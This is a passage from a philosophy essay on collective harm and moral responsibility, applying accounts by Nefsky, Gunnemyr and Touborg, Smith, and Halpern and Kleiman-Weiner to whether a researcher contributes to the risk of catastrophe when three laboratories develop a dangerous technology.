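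Nefsky also doubts that adding to a harmful quantity is enough to make someone a participant. Suppose two villains open the locks of a canal to drown a man who can't swim. You jump in to save him, and your body raises the water level by an amount that could not make things worse. You have raised the water that is drowning him, but you have not joined the attempt to kill him, and the rise gives you no reason to stay on the bank.

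### People, mechanisms and unwilling colleagues

Fanciullo accepts for the sake of argument that each person in the desert case has a reason to give a pint. In his case One Mechanism, you still have a pint, but the other donors are replaced by a single mechanism that will release either 9,999 pints or none. You are as confident that it will release the 9,999 pints as you were that enough people would give. Adding your pint now seems pointless, but Nefsky's conditions appear to give you a reason to add it, because the thirst may continue as a result of too little water in the cart.

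She could reply that her third condition refers to a shortage of acts, and that mechanisms do not act. Fanciullo therefore imagines replacing the other 9,999 people with mechanisms, each as likely to release one pint as the person it replaces was to give one. Your pint would have the same causal role as before. If the reply is right, this replacement removes your reason to give. He finds this implausible, and even more so if everyone else on earth will die without the water.

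Fanciullo also considers a case in which the other people don't intend to give, but are standing on a slippery floor and may accidentally throw their water into the cart. If we count these accidents as acts of adding water, Nefsky's account gives you as much reason to contribute as if the others were generous. Fanciullo thinks you have less. He tentatively suggests that your reason depends on whether the others are willing to contribute if enough people will, rather than on what they may do.

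A catastrophe at the laboratories would depend both on people's choices and on how the technology behaves, so these cases matter there. If the laboratories are certain to carry on and only the technology is in doubt, the researcher's position is close to One Mechanism, and resigning might understandably strike her as pointless. If the outcome depends on whether enough staff at several companies leave, she is closer to the people with the pints. Fanciullo's suggestion would also give her more reason to leave if her colleagues would go once enough others did than if they would stay regardless. That seems sensible as advice, but it is lenient towards a thoroughly unwilling workforce, because each person's unwillingness weakens everyone else's reason to leave.

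Hindriks, in *The Problem of Insignificant Hands* (2022), defends a similar limit on obligations. He argues that people are obliged to contribute only if they have a good enough prospect of helping and can raise the probability of the outcome sufficiently. Gunnemyr and Touborg, in *Reasons for action* (2022), object to applying this idea to reasons. They imagine three people who live by a lake and are painting their boats. The lake's ecosystem will collapse if two or more of them use a cheap toxic paint. If all three are unwilling to use the safer paint, none of them has any prospect of saving the lake. The idea then implies that none has a reason to use the safer paint, so nobody has ignored a reason even though the ecosystem collapses.

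### Making an outcome more secure

Gunnemyr and Touborg want a theory on which each boat owner has a reason to use the safer paint. They also think Nefsky's account implies reasons that don't exist. For example, you and Sally are on opposite sides of a wall in a game show, and each of you can raise a hand at a signal or keep it down. If you both do the same thing, you each win a million dollars, and otherwise you get nothing. Sally raises her hand. On Nefsky's account, you have a reason to keep yours down, because Sally might have kept hers down, and then keeping yours down would have helped. Gunnemyr and Touborg think you have no such reason, given that Sally raises her hand.

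Their alternative is that you have a reason to do one thing rather than another if it makes a better outcome more secure and a worse outcome less secure. Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, gives the example of a beautiful lawn that will be ruined if enough people take a short cut across it. Each crossing brings the lawn closer to ruin, even if the lawn would look the same without that crossing.

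Gunnemyr and Touborg measure the security of an outcome at a given time by comparing what actually happens with what would have happened if the people involved had chosen differently. If the outcome occurs, it is more secure the more the actual situation would have to differ for it not to occur. If it doesn't occur, it has negative security, and it is more secure the less the situation would have to differ for it to occur. They assess this difference at the time of the act, and in simple cases we can measure it by counting how many people would have to choose differently.

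In their case Nuclear Safety, you and Suzy are engineers at a nuclear power plant. You both notice a problem and, at the same moment, each press a button that is enough on its own to shut the reactor down safely. Because you both press, a disaster would have required two people to choose differently. If you had not pressed, Suzy would still have prevented the disaster, but it would have required only one person to choose differently. Pressing your button therefore made the safe shutdown more secure. The same is true of Suzy, so you both had a reason to press, although neither of you made a difference to whether the disaster happened.

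The three-laboratory case has the same structure as the three-boat case. Suppose the technology is dangerous and any two of the laboratories would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

| Laboratories that carry on | Is there a catastrophe? | Laboratories that would have to choose differently to change this |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | 2 |
| 2 | Yes | 1 |
| 1 | No | 1 |
| 0 | No | 2 |

If all three laboratories are carrying on, one of them stopping would not prevent the catastrophe, but only one more would then have to stop to prevent it. On this account, that gives each laboratory a reason to stop. The same reasoning applies to a researcher who would be replaced if she resigned. Suppose each laboratory depends on a single post, and each post has a replacement ready to fill it. Emptying two posts would require two researchers to resign and their two replacements to refuse the job. Once our researcher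 has resigned, only three people would still have to choose differently, so her resignation brings safety one step closer even though her replacement takes the job.

### When the catastrophe never comes

People might stop in time to prevent a catastrophe. In the third row of the table, two laboratories have closed and one is still working on a dangerous technology. The remaining laboratory's work is harmless on its own, but it leaves the world one decision away from catastrophe instead of two. On the security account, that laboratory had a reason to stop even if no catastrophe ever happens.

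The technology might also turn out to have been safe all along. Gunnemyr and Touborg call the set of relevant possibilities the "possibility horizon". It includes every combination of choices open to the people involved and, as a rule of thumb, keeps everything else as it actually is. If the technology is in fact safe, no possibility within the horizon includes a catastrophe, however many laboratories carry on. Safety is then completely secure whatever the researcher does, so she has no reason of this kind to stop.

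They allow that the horizon may sometimes need to be wider. In Fanciullo's case of the 9,999 mechanisms, for instance, it might include the possibility that each mechanism fails, and they think our uncertainty about whether to include it explains why our intuitions about the case are weak. We could likewise include the possibility that the technology is dangerous. But this does not restore the researcher's reason to stop while all three laboratories are working. Whether three laboratories or two are working on a safe technology, only the technology would have to be different for a catastrophe to occur, because two laboratories are enough to cause one. One laboratory's stopping would make safety more secure only if another had already stopped.

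Whether the researcher has a reason to stop depends on a fact about the technology that she doesn't know. Gunnemyr and Touborg are concerned with objective reasons, which depend on all the relevant information. Nefsky allows that a person who doesn't know whether her act could help may still have a subjective reason, based on what she knows. The researcher could reason in the same way about security. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the technology is dangerous, there is a 10 per cent chance that she has an objective reason to stop, and she might sensibly act on that. How seriously she takes the reason would then depend on its probability.

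Security cannot replace that probability, because a catastrophe may be one decision away when that decision is very unlikely, or five decisions away when all five are likely. Gunnemyr and Touborg set aside how strong these reasons are, so their account does not establish how much a remote chance of extinction should weigh against an ordinary career.

Gunnemyr and Touborg trace people's mixed feelings about such cases to the choice of horizon. Someone who says "the other two will carry on whatever I do" is leaving out the possibilities in which the others stop. Within that narrower horizon, the researcher has no reason to stop even if the technology is dangerous. Gunnemyr and Touborg prefer the wider horizon because they hold that if a group ends up with a worse outcome than it could have reached by acting differently, at least one member failed to do something they had reason to do. If all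 the members are in the same position, each must have had that reason. Anyone who thinks a group can do badly without any member going wrong will reject this principle and may keep to the narrower horizon.

### From a reason to blame

A person can have a reason to stop without being obligated to stop. Nefsky thinks our obligations in collective cases are usually imperfect in Kant's sense, so people must refrain from driving and flying enough of the time, but not on every occasion when they could. She agrees with those who say that a single drive on a sunny Sunday afternoon is not wrong. We can only tell whether a driver has done enough by looking at her choices over a longer period. This account fits driving better than it fits the researcher, who may face one decision about resigning that matters more than all her others.

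To blame her afterwards, we would also need to know what she could have found out about the technology, what she would have lost by leaving, and whether she took the danger seriously when she decided to stay. Gunnemyr accordingly explains blame separately from reasons, by asking whether a person's poor quality of will caused what we blame her for. If the technology proves safe, Nefsky's account may still show that the researcher had a reason to stop, but that reason alone would not establish that she deserves blame for staying.

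## Treating the probability of catastrophe as the thing contributed to

The tenants' boxes block the fire escape whether or not the building ever burns, and perhaps the laboratories have likewise already created a risk. If their work has given the world a one-in-four chance of a catastrophe, that chance exists today, and the laboratories may count as contributors to it. This proposal keeps the NESS test unchanged, including the requirement that the outcome must have occurred, but applies it to the risk of a catastrophe instead of the catastrophe itself.

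A risk can have contributors only if it is a feature of the world that people's acts can bring about. Stefánsson's account of risk would make it such a feature. Following the philosopher Richard Bradley, he treats an objective probability as the degree of belief of an ideal reasoner who is as well informed as possible about the relevant facts. No such reasoner has to exist, because facts outside anyone's mind determine what the reasoner would believe. Stefánsson compares risk in this sense to temperature. To extend his comparison, three heaters can each help keep a room above 25 degrees even if two would have been enough.

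Stefánsson uses this account to argue that a risk can be a harm, not to work out who contributed to one. Applying the NESS test to a level of risk goes beyond both his argument and Braham and van Hees's theory. All the figures for the laboratories are illustrative.

### Three separate dangers

Suppose each of the three laboratories' technologies has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by itself, whereas in the earlier examples it took two laboratories to cause one. The chances are independent, so a disaster at one laboratory would not make one at another more or less likely. The world avoids catastrophe only if all three technologies prove safe, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9 per cent. The risk of catastrophe is therefore 27.1 per cent, compared with 19 per cent if there were only two laboratories. The third adds 8.1 percentage points rather than 10 because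 its technology affects whether a catastrophe occurs only if the other two prove safe.

The outcome can also be defined as a risk of at least 15 per cent. Laboratories A and B together guarantee that outcome whatever C does, and B without A would not, so A is a necessary element of a sufficient set. The same reasoning applies to B and C. All three are therefore causes of the risk being this high, even though it would still be above 15 per cent if any one of them closed. The three walkers were causes of the jogger's rescue in the same way.

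In general, a laboratory contributes to a risk of at least *r* if it belongs to a group of active laboratories that would create a risk of at least *r* by themselves, but less than *r* without it. It makes a difference only if the risk from all the laboratories together would fall below *r* without it. The researcher also contributes if her laboratory's 10 per cent depends on her work.

The rule assumes that laboratories can only add to the risk. Suppose laboratory C has designed a safeguard that would reduce the risk from A and B to 5 per cent, but keeps it secret. Beckers's formal version of the test requires A and B to guarantee a risk of at least 15 per cent whatever C does. They no longer do, because C could publish the safeguard. But A and B together with C's silence do guarantee that risk, so C contributes to it by keeping the safeguard secret, apart from anything it builds.

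### One flaw in all three designs

The laboratories' dangers may not be independent. Suppose they all use the same design, which has an unnoticed flaw with a 10 per cent chance of being fatal. If the flaw is fatal, every laboratory will cause a catastrophe; otherwise none will. The risk is then 10 per cent whether there is one laboratory or three. The last column of the table combines shared and independent dangers, with a 5 per cent chance that a shared flaw is fatal and a separate 5 per cent danger at each laboratory.

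| Laboratories at work | Risk with separate dangers | Risk with one shared flaw | Risk with some of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 9.8% |
| 2 | 19% | 10% | 14.3% |
| 3 | 27.1% | 10% | 18.5% |

When the laboratories share the same flaw, each one alone is enough to produce a risk of at least 10 per cent. Each is therefore a cause of that risk on the NESS test, even though closing it would not bring the risk below 10 per cent while another stays open.

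The researcher said that closing her laboratory would leave the danger as great as before. That is true if the danger comes entirely from a shared flaw, but if the dangers are separate, closing it would cut the risk from 27.1 per cent to 19 per cent. In the mixed case, the risk would fall by about four percentage points. Her excuse therefore depends on how much of the danger comes from what the laboratories have in common, which is an engineering question she may be unable to answer.

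Contributing to a risk also differs from running a chance of being a cause, which is what Barry and Øverland weigh. Suppose that if the shared flaw is fatal, the first laboratory to finish will cause the catastrophe before the others can, and that each is equally likely to finish first. Each then has a chance of about 3.3 per cent of being the cause. But each is already one of the causes of the whole 10 per cent risk, since that risk would exist if it were the only laboratory. (How to divide the 10 per cent into shares, if we should divide it at all, is a separate problem.)

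### Choosing a level of risk

Nothing in the story gives us a reason to choose 15 per cent. If we choose another level for the laboratories with separate dangers, some of the verdicts change.

| Level of risk | How many laboratories are enough | Does each contribute? | Does each make a difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 5% | Any one | Yes | No |
| At least 15% | Any two | Yes | No |
| At least 25% | All three | Yes | Yes |
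| At least 30% | The risk is never this high | No | No |

Whether the researcher's laboratory makes a difference depends on which level of probability is chosen. It does at 25 per cent but not at 15, so people can choose the level that suits their case. Whether it contributes varies less with the level chosen. All three laboratories contribute to every level up to 27.1 per cent, but only because they are equally dangerous.

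If an amateur also builds a small version of the technology at home, with a separate 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk rises from 27.1 per cent to about 27.17 per cent. He is not a cause of the risk being at least 15 per cent, because no group of laboratories falls so little short of that level that adding him would reach it. But the risk would be below 27.15 per cent without him, so he is a cause of its being at least that high. Almost any act that adds to the danger, even the electrician's, will likewise be necessary for the risk to reach some level.

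Some defenders of the NESS test accept a refinement that counts even more people as contributors. Suppose a hundred litres of oil would poison a pond, and one factory releases 110 litres while its neighbour releases 20. Under the refinement, the neighbour contributes to the poisoning even though the factory's oil was enough by itself, because the factory released at least 80 litres, and 80 litres would not have been enough without the neighbour's 20. This seems right about the pond, where all the oil mixes together. The same reasoning about risk would make a contributor of anyone who adds any danger. The laboratories have created a risk of at least 14.95 per cent, and the amateur takes it past 15, so he would contribute to a 15 per cent risk after all.

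One reply is to use a level of risk that matters morally for its own sake. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (Smith 2024) discusses the idea that we each have a right that others not subject us to a risk above some threshold. If there is such a threshold, or if governments have agreed on a limit, then a breach of it is a definite state of affairs, and we can ask who contributed to it. The limit would have to be low, though. If it were 15 per cent, a single laboratory with a 10 per cent chance of killing a great many people would not contribute to any breach. If it were a more believable one in a million, say, each laboratory would breach it alone. The NESS test is then hardly needed for the laboratories, but it still matters for people who each add much less risk than the limit allows.

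We could also decline to choose. Gunnemyr and Touborg face a similar problem in the desert case, because nobody can say exactly how many pints it takes to relieve the thirst fully. Suppose 6,000 other people have each given a pint. If full relief begins at 9,000 pints, your pint reduces the number still missing from 3,000 to 2,999. If it begins at some other number, your pint still brings full relief one pint closer. Gunnemyr and Touborg conclude that a claim is true if it holds on every acceptable way of making a vague term precise, so we don't have to pick a threshold.

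Their argument concerns the security of an outcome, but we can also apply it to levels of risk. If "a grave risk" could reasonably mean anything from 5 to 25 per cent, we can say that all three laboratories contribute to a grave risk without settling on a number. We cannot say that each laboratory makes a difference without settling on one, because that is true if "a grave risk" means 25 per cent and false if it means 15. The amateur's case also remains unsettled unless we adopt the refinement about the pond. That may be the right result, since people's intuitions about very small contributors are unsettled too.

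### Treating risk as a quantity

We may do better to drop levels and ask how much each person adds to the risk. Professional risk analysts already work with numbers rather than thresholds. According to *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, they use "risk" in a technical sense, meaning probability times severity, when comparing options such as nuclear power and fossil fuels. On this approach, each laboratory with its own separate danger adds 8.1 points to the risk, given the other two. The amateur adds less than a tenth of a point, so we can treat his contribution as trivial without denying that it exists.

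*Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation* likewise measures responsibility in units of probability, so it can assign some responsibility for a danger that did not result in harm. In one of its examples, someone hesitates before rescuing a stranger, happens to get a second chance, and takes it. On the paper's account, this person is partly responsible for having risked the stranger's life.

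Quantifying each laboratory's contribution to the risk helps less when the laboratories share a flaw. *Emergence and Incremental Probability* (2022), a post on the blog *Philosophy, et cetera*, defends the principle that if a collection of small increments makes a difference, at least one of the increments does, and suggests that this is clearest in terms of probability. If the three laboratories open one after another, the principle plainly holds, because the first raises the risk from zero to 10 per cent and the others add nothing. But the researcher's laboratory may not have been the first, and if all three opened on the same day, none of them was. Now that all three are at work, closing any one of them would not reduce the risk.

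We moved from the catastrophe to its probability because there was no catastrophe to contribute to, but that probability would be the same without any one of its contributors, so the original problem returns. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) runs into the same difficulty with its measure, which scores a moving agent by how far it reduces the moves open to another. In one case, two agents accelerate from opposite sides towards a third standing still between them. Together they leave it no feasible move, but each scores zero because the other would have hit it anyway. The paper's response is that the measure covers only individuals, and that such cases call for an account of group responsibility.

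The same could be said of the laboratories: as a group they add 10 points, and individually they add none. The NESS test has an advantage over simple addition and subtraction here, because it connects a researcher to the group's 10 points by counting her laboratory among the causes of the risk. But this will persuade only people who already accept the test for harms. Someone who thinks the third shoveller did not help to drown Robinson, because Robinson would have drowned anyway, has the same reason to think that the third laboratory did not help to create the risk. Treating the risk as the outcome therefore answers the objection that nothing has happened yet, but not the objection that the researcher makes no difference.

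### Warnings and undiscovered flaws

If the risk is a probability given somebody's evidence, the proposal absurdly counts a tester who publishes a warning about the flaw in the shared design as a contributor to the risk. If her warning raises everyone's estimate from 10 to 30 per cent, the warning was necessary for the probability given the public evidence to be at least 15 per cent. A laboratory that hid the flaw would have kept the risk down, and the engineer who introduced the flaw would have contributed nothing until the tester found it.

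Smith also favours an evidence-based reading of probability, but he asks more narrowly how probable it is that harm would result from an action, given the evidence that someone has performed it. This largely removes the absurdity. A catastrophe at the laboratories would not result from the tester's warning, unless perhaps a rival used it to copy the design. Her warning adds to our evidence about the risk that the laboratories create, but she doesn't help create that risk by giving it.

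Smith points out that the answer can depend on how much we include in the description of the action, and he leaves the harder cases open. The researcher's work is surely one of them. A catastrophe seems unlikely if we know only that she writes software, and more likely if we also know that her software goes into a system with a known flaw. To stop her from choosing the more flattering description, we could include whatever she knew or could easily have found out. That works for judging blame, but it would still omit the engineer's undiscovered flaw.

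Stefánsson's ideal reasoner gives the right answer about both the tester and the engineer. The reasoner already knows about the flaw, so the tester's warning does not change the risk, whereas the engineer raised the risk as soon as he introduced the flaw. But a reasoner who knows that much may also know whether the flaw is fatal. If so, the risk was either zero or 100 per cent from the start, and the figure of 10 per cent only described our ignorance.

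### If the future is already settled

The difficulty may extend to every risk. In a deterministic world, the present state of things and the laws of nature fix everything that will happen, so anyone who knew all the facts could be certain whether the catastrophe will happen. If the technology will prove safe, there is no 10 per cent risk for the researcher to have contributed to. In *What's Wrong with Risk?*, Parr and Slavny (2019) raise what they call the Determinism Objection against two accounts of why it can be wrong to impose a pure risk. They write, in a sentence Rowe quotes in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, that many such risks "exist only in the mind of the risk-taker".

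In Rowe's own example, Beth aims a gun at Adam, who hasn't noticed her. The gun will fire if a lottery machine holding twenty balls draws number 13. Suppose a perfect predictor who knows all the prior causes can tell that number 13 will not come up. Stefánsson accepts that if such a prediction is possible, the best possible judgement is that Adam is safe, and he faces no objective risk. If it isn't possible, Adam may well face one, even in a deterministic world. On this view, the laboratories' risk would depend on how much anyone could possibly find out about the technology. Ten per cent could be the correct figure only if even the best possible investigation could not establish whether the catastrophe will happen.

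Gunnemyr and Touborg assume deterministic laws throughout, and they note that under such laws an act raises the probability of an outcome only if the outcome would not have happened without it. They don't need probabilities between 0 and 1, because they count how many people would have to choose differently. But anyone who claims that the researcher contributed to a 10 per cent risk does need such probabilities.

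The best reply is to measure the chance relative to some of the facts rather than all of them. A fair die has a one-in-six chance of landing on four, given its shape and the way people throw dice, even if the exact motion of the hand determines the result. Similarly, the chance of catastrophe might be 10 per cent given the design, the number of laboratories and the results of their safety tests. Rowe, like those he criticises, assumes that objective chances can exist in a deterministic world.

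We have no long record of similar cases for a single new technology, as we do for throws of dice, so we have to decide which facts count and what the probability means. Dawid's *On individual risk* reviews many interpretations of probability, some starting from groups and others from individual cases, and concludes that individual risk remains a "subtle and elusive" concept. The claim that the researcher contributed to a 10 per cent risk is therefore incomplete unless we specify the facts behind the figure, since other facts may give a different one. For a judgement about blame, the relevant facts are probably those she could have known at the time, but a government deciding whether to close the laboratories should use everything its inspectors can discover.

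The facts may not support a single probability. *Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation* distinguishes cases where the probabilities are known from cases where we can only list the possibilities. Suppose we know only that each laboratory separately poses the same risk, somewhere between 1 and 10 per cent. The total risk could then be anywhere from 3 to 27.1 per cent, so we cannot say whether it is at least 15 per cent, let alone who contributed to a risk of that size.

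We also have to decide whether to treat other people's future choices as facts. If we take it as given that two laboratories with the shared flaw will carry on, closing the third changes nothing. *Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation* generally forbids people to rely on how likely others are to act, because each soldier in a firing squad could excuse himself by saying somebody else would almost certainly shoot. On its measure, a researcher would therefore score zero if she knew the other laboratories had already passed the point of no return, but not if she were merely sure they would go on.

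### Risk as a departure from what is normal

All these difficulties concern risk as a probability. Smith thinks the word has another legitimate meaning. He compares a man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping neighbour with a man who makes toast, which has perhaps a one-in-billions chance of starting a fire that kills her. The roulette is just as unlikely to kill her if the man picks his revolver at random from a large enough collection that contains only one bullet. Yet bystanders may still use force to stop him, and a court may still punish him, whereas nobody may break a man's fingers to stop him from making toast.

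Smith's explanation is that the neighbour's death would be a normal result of the roulette and an abnormal result of the toast. By "normal" he means that it would need no special explanation, even if it rarely happened. The bullet had to be in some chamber, and it could as easily have been in the one that fired as in any other. If the toaster killed her, we would ask what had gone wrong with the wiring, why the fire spread and why nobody raised the alarm.

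To measure this, Smith ranks possible situations by how normal they are, starting at zero for the most normal. The abnormality of a harm is the rank of the most normal situations in which the action leads to the harm, minus the rank of the most normal situations in which someone performs the action. A death by roulette has an abnormality of zero, which makes the risk as high as it can be, however many revolvers there are. Smith calls risk measured this way "normic" risk. He does not want it to replace probability, since he agrees that doubling the number of revolvers halves the risk in the ordinary sense. But he thinks our right against risk is a right not to be exposed by others to a high normic risk.

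Smith does not discuss dangers that several people create together, so applying his idea to the laboratories extends it. If the technology is so poorly understood that a disaster would be one of its ordinary outcomes, a single laboratory already creates the highest possible normic risk. Closing one of the three laboratories would then lower the probability of catastrophe from 27.1 to 19 per cent but leave the normic risk unchanged. Each laboratory would be a cause of that risk on the NESS test, but none would make a difference to it, even though their dangers are separate.

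If a catastrophe could happen only after several reliable safeguards had failed, the normic risk would be low, and it would stay low however many laboratories opened. Smith proves a similar result about victims, that if it would be normal for somebody in a group to come to harm, there must be a particular member for whom it would be normal. The same argument works for laboratories that could each cause a catastrophe alone. Whenever one of them causes it, some particular laboratory does, so the normic risk from all of them is no higher than the normic risk from the riskiest one.

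Small probabilities can add up to a large one. If a thousand laboratories each had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be about 63 per cent. On the normic view, though, each laboratory could truthfully say that neither it nor the whole group was creating a high risk. That is very hard to accept when the harm is a catastrophe.

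Smith faces a milder version of this problem. A man can dump a chemical in a river, where a million people downstream each run an independent one-in-a-million chance of harm, or in a pond, where one neighbour runs a one-in-a-thousand chance. The river carries about a 63 per cent chance that somebody will be harmed. But if fences and penalties keep people away from the water, so that any injury would need special explanation, Smith's view can favour the river. He replies that anyone who thinks the river is always worse should appeal to something other than individual rights. He also mentions that we could accept a right against high probabilities of harm alongside the right against high normic risks. That combination seems much safer for catastrophes, since a 63 per cent chance of a disaster that kills everyone gives each person a 63 per cent chance of being killed.

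Normic risk may be more useful for deciding how far a contributor is responsible. Smith tentatively suggests that if the toaster killed the neighbour, the man would not be fully responsible, because the death would be partly due to faults he did not know about and could not control. If the bullet killed her, he would be fully responsible, however small the chance had been. If Smith is right, a researcher could not excuse herself by citing a low probability of disaster if disaster was one of the normal results of her work. She might have a partial excuse if the disaster required an unforeseeable failure in somebody else's safeguards.

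But this does not help with a contributor who was not needed to create the risk. Suppose three people each put a bullet into the same six-chambered revolver before somebody else spins the cylinder and fires it at a sleeping man. One bullet is enough to make his death a normal result, so the third person adds nothing to the normic risk. The third person does raise the probability of death from two in six to three in six, and that may be the most natural thing to hold against him.

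## The view that only raising the probability counts

Perhaps all that matters about loading the third bullet is how much it raises the sleeping man's chance of death. On this view, we ask how likely the harm was given what someone did, how likely it would have been if she had done something else, and how bad the harm is. We don't have to work out who belongs to a sufficient set or whether a risk can have contributors. If the three laboratories pose separate dangers and the researcher's resignation would close hers, she is answerable for 8.1 percentage points of risk. She isn't answerable for anything if nothing she could do would change the probability.

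As a theory of what we ought to do, this view is the expected consequences approach. *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits* (Nye, Youngman and Williams, 2024) defines it as the view that our reasons for an act consist of the benefits it may bring about, including the prevention of harm, weighted by their size and likelihood.

### Small chances of great harms

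In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) calls it a mistake to ignore a small chance when the stakes are high enough. People often ignore such chances because they think one person's act doesn't matter if it is very unlikely to change anything. Parfit cites an estimate that a vote in a large marginal state has about one chance in a hundred million of deciding an American presidential election, which at the time affected two hundred million Americans. Voting for the better candidate therefore has a positive expected net benefit if the average American would gain more than half of what the voter gives up to vote.

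A nuclear engineer might reasonably disregard a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but not the same chance of killing a million people. How often we take the chance also matters. If each of many components has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, disregarding chances that small will fairly soon lead to a catastrophe.

Suppose the researcher's resignation had a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people. Resigning would then save eight lives in expectation, which seems a strong reason to give up a job. In the blog post *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell calls treating such a chance as zero the "Rounding to Zero Fallacy".

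However, her chance of making a difference could be too small even for this argument. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson, 2018) argues that we can know enough about a system to see that one more act will almost certainly have no effect. Hedden examines Budolfson's example in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*. Richard prints 20,000 T-shirts a month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He would print more only if he sold over 18,000, so there is virtually no chance that one extra purchase will increase production. A laboratory with a long list of qualified applicants may be just as insensitive to one resignation.

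Hedden replies that spare capacity moves the thresholds but doesn't remove them. Somebody who doesn't know where they are must allow for the chance that her act will cross one, and thresholds that people rarely cross tend to have larger effects. For example, if a laboratory cancels a fifty-person project after every fiftieth resignation, a researcher who resigns without knowing how many others have left has a one-in-fifty chance of ending a project. He concedes that a person who knows where the thresholds are and what others will do may correctly conclude that her act has almost no expected effect. A researcher who helps with hiring might know both. But Chappell points out in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) that such confidence depends on other people's behaviour staying predictable. Someone considering a change for moral reasons should allow for the possibility that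 others will soon do the same.

### Whether it matters to be one of the causes

These arguments show that small chances count. To show that nothing else counts, a defender of the view also has to explain why being a cause seems to matter when it doesn't. Parfit imagines that he can save either one person's life or another person's arm. If he doesn't save the life, someone else certainly will, but only he can save the arm. He should save the arm, even though saving the life would make him a cause of a much greater benefit.

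Chappell raises the stakes in *Valuing Unnecessary Causal Contributions* (2015). A trustworthy demon will destroy the world unless at least fifty people vote against it, but he will also torture one puppy for each vote against. As you enter the booth, your x-ray vision lets you see that fifty people have already voted against. Surely you should not add another vote, since it would save nobody and a puppy would be tortured. Chappell thinks the answer would be the same if the only downside of voting were losing a lollipop. If the value of contributing to an outcome were proportional to the value of the outcome, helping to save the world would be worth far more than a lollipop. He concludes that unnecessary contributions have almost no value.

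But the case is about helping to cause something good, and we may care more about not helping to cause something terrible. Suppose instead that the demon will destroy the world if at least fifty people vote for it, that fifty already have, and that he will spare a puppy some pain for each further vote. A fifty-first voter would be a cause of the destruction on the NESS test, because her vote and any forty-nine others are just enough. If only probabilities and consequences matter, she should cast that vote. Many people would hesitate, which suggests that helping to cause a harm matters more than helping to cause a benefit. If she should still vote to spare the puppy, her reason not to help cause the destruction must be weak.

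Nefsky could accept Chappell's verdict, since a further vote is superfluous once there are fifty. Nye and colleagues argue against her account more directly. They hold that the strength of any reason to contribute to a shared effort, whether it concerns fairness, virtue or helping, must be proportional to the expected benefit of the contribution. Otherwise, they say, we cannot explain why we should put our time into one effort rather than another.

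In one of their cases, you can help to organise a union on either the day shift or the night shift. The day shift needs three organisers. If a childcare bill passes, which has a 50 per cent chance, three other people will come forward and you won't be needed. If it fails, nobody else will come forward, and you won't be enough on your own. The night shift needs four organisers, and you have a 50 per cent chance of persuading three others to join you. You should obviously choose the night shift, because there you have an even chance of making the difference. But on Nye and colleagues' reading of Nefsky, the two options tie, because each drive has an even chance of success and you would be one of four organisers in either.

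The argument is convincing about which shift to choose. But Nye and colleagues allow that when we judge in hindsight how responsible someone was, our intuitions may be torn between how much the outcome depended on her act and how large a part the act played in producing it. Their argument therefore leaves open whether blame, like our reasons for acting, should depend only on how much an act raises the probability of the outcome.

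### A formula for blame

Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner apply the same idea to blame. They compare what a person did with each thing she could have done instead:

blame relative to an alternative = (probability of the outcome given her act − probability given the alternative) × (N − extra cost of the alternative) ÷ N

An agent's degree of blame for an outcome is her highest score against any alternative. Each score is the product of two terms. The first is how much more likely her act made the outcome than the alternative would have, and it is zero if the alternative would have made the outcome more likely. The second shrinks as the alternative's added cost to her grows. It depends on N, a number larger than the cost of any option, and a larger N means that costs excuse less. Suppose Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. The difference in probability is as large as it can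 be, but if we give costs a lot of weight by choosing a small N, the second term is close to zero, so we hardly blame him.

Suppose the laboratories pose separate dangers, and the researcher's laboratory has a one-in-five chance of failing to replace her and having to close if she resigns. Resigning would then lower the risk by a fifth of 8.1 points, or about 1.6. If N is 100 and resigning would cost her 25 more than staying, her blame for staying is about 1.2 points. We can apply the formula to her today because it does not require a catastrophe to occur. However, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also treat causation as part of moral responsibility.

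If an equally good replacement is certain, her score for failing to resign is zero, so on this view reducing the risk gives her no reason to resign. But resigning is only one alternative, and the formula uses whichever gives the highest score. She might warn a regulator, persuade colleagues to leave with her, or work on a safeguard that nobody else would build. If one of these would lower the risk by a point with little sacrifice, she is to blame for about a point, however easily her laboratory could replace her. If her replacement would be more careless, she has a reason to stay.

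A person cannot escape blame by convincing herself that nothing would help. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warning about patients with heart conditions. They would judge him by the probability of harm he should have assigned given that warning.

Vallentyne (2010), in *Brute Luck and Responsibility*, also measures partial responsibility by an increase in probability, but his baseline is the objective chance of the outcome just before the person chose, given that she would make some autonomous choice. That chance depends on how likely she was to take each option. Suppose the researcher's resignation would certainly close her laboratory, but she was 90 per cent likely to stay. The risk just before she chose was then about 26.3 per cent, and by staying she raised it to 27.1 per cent. On his account she is responsible for 0.8 percentage points,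 whereas a comparison with resigning gives 8.1.

Vallentyne accepts such results because he regards the dispositions a person brings to her first choice as a matter of luck. He adds that her past choices may have shaped her later dispositions, and that she can be responsible for those choices too. But on his view, the more determined the researcher is to stay, the less responsible she is for this decision. Braham and van Hees thought it would be strange to excuse a sniper because he was determined to kill, and the same objection seems fair here. Comparing her act with the best alternative avoids the problem.

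### A hundred fishermen

In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Meir Friedenberg and Halpern test the formula on a hundred fishermen who live by a lake. If ten or more of them overfish, all the fish will die. Each thinks it very likely that at least ten others will overfish, so he overfishes too, and the fish die. Each fisherman scores almost zero because he could hardly have changed the outcome. We cannot say he should have expected something else, since the others did what he predicted.

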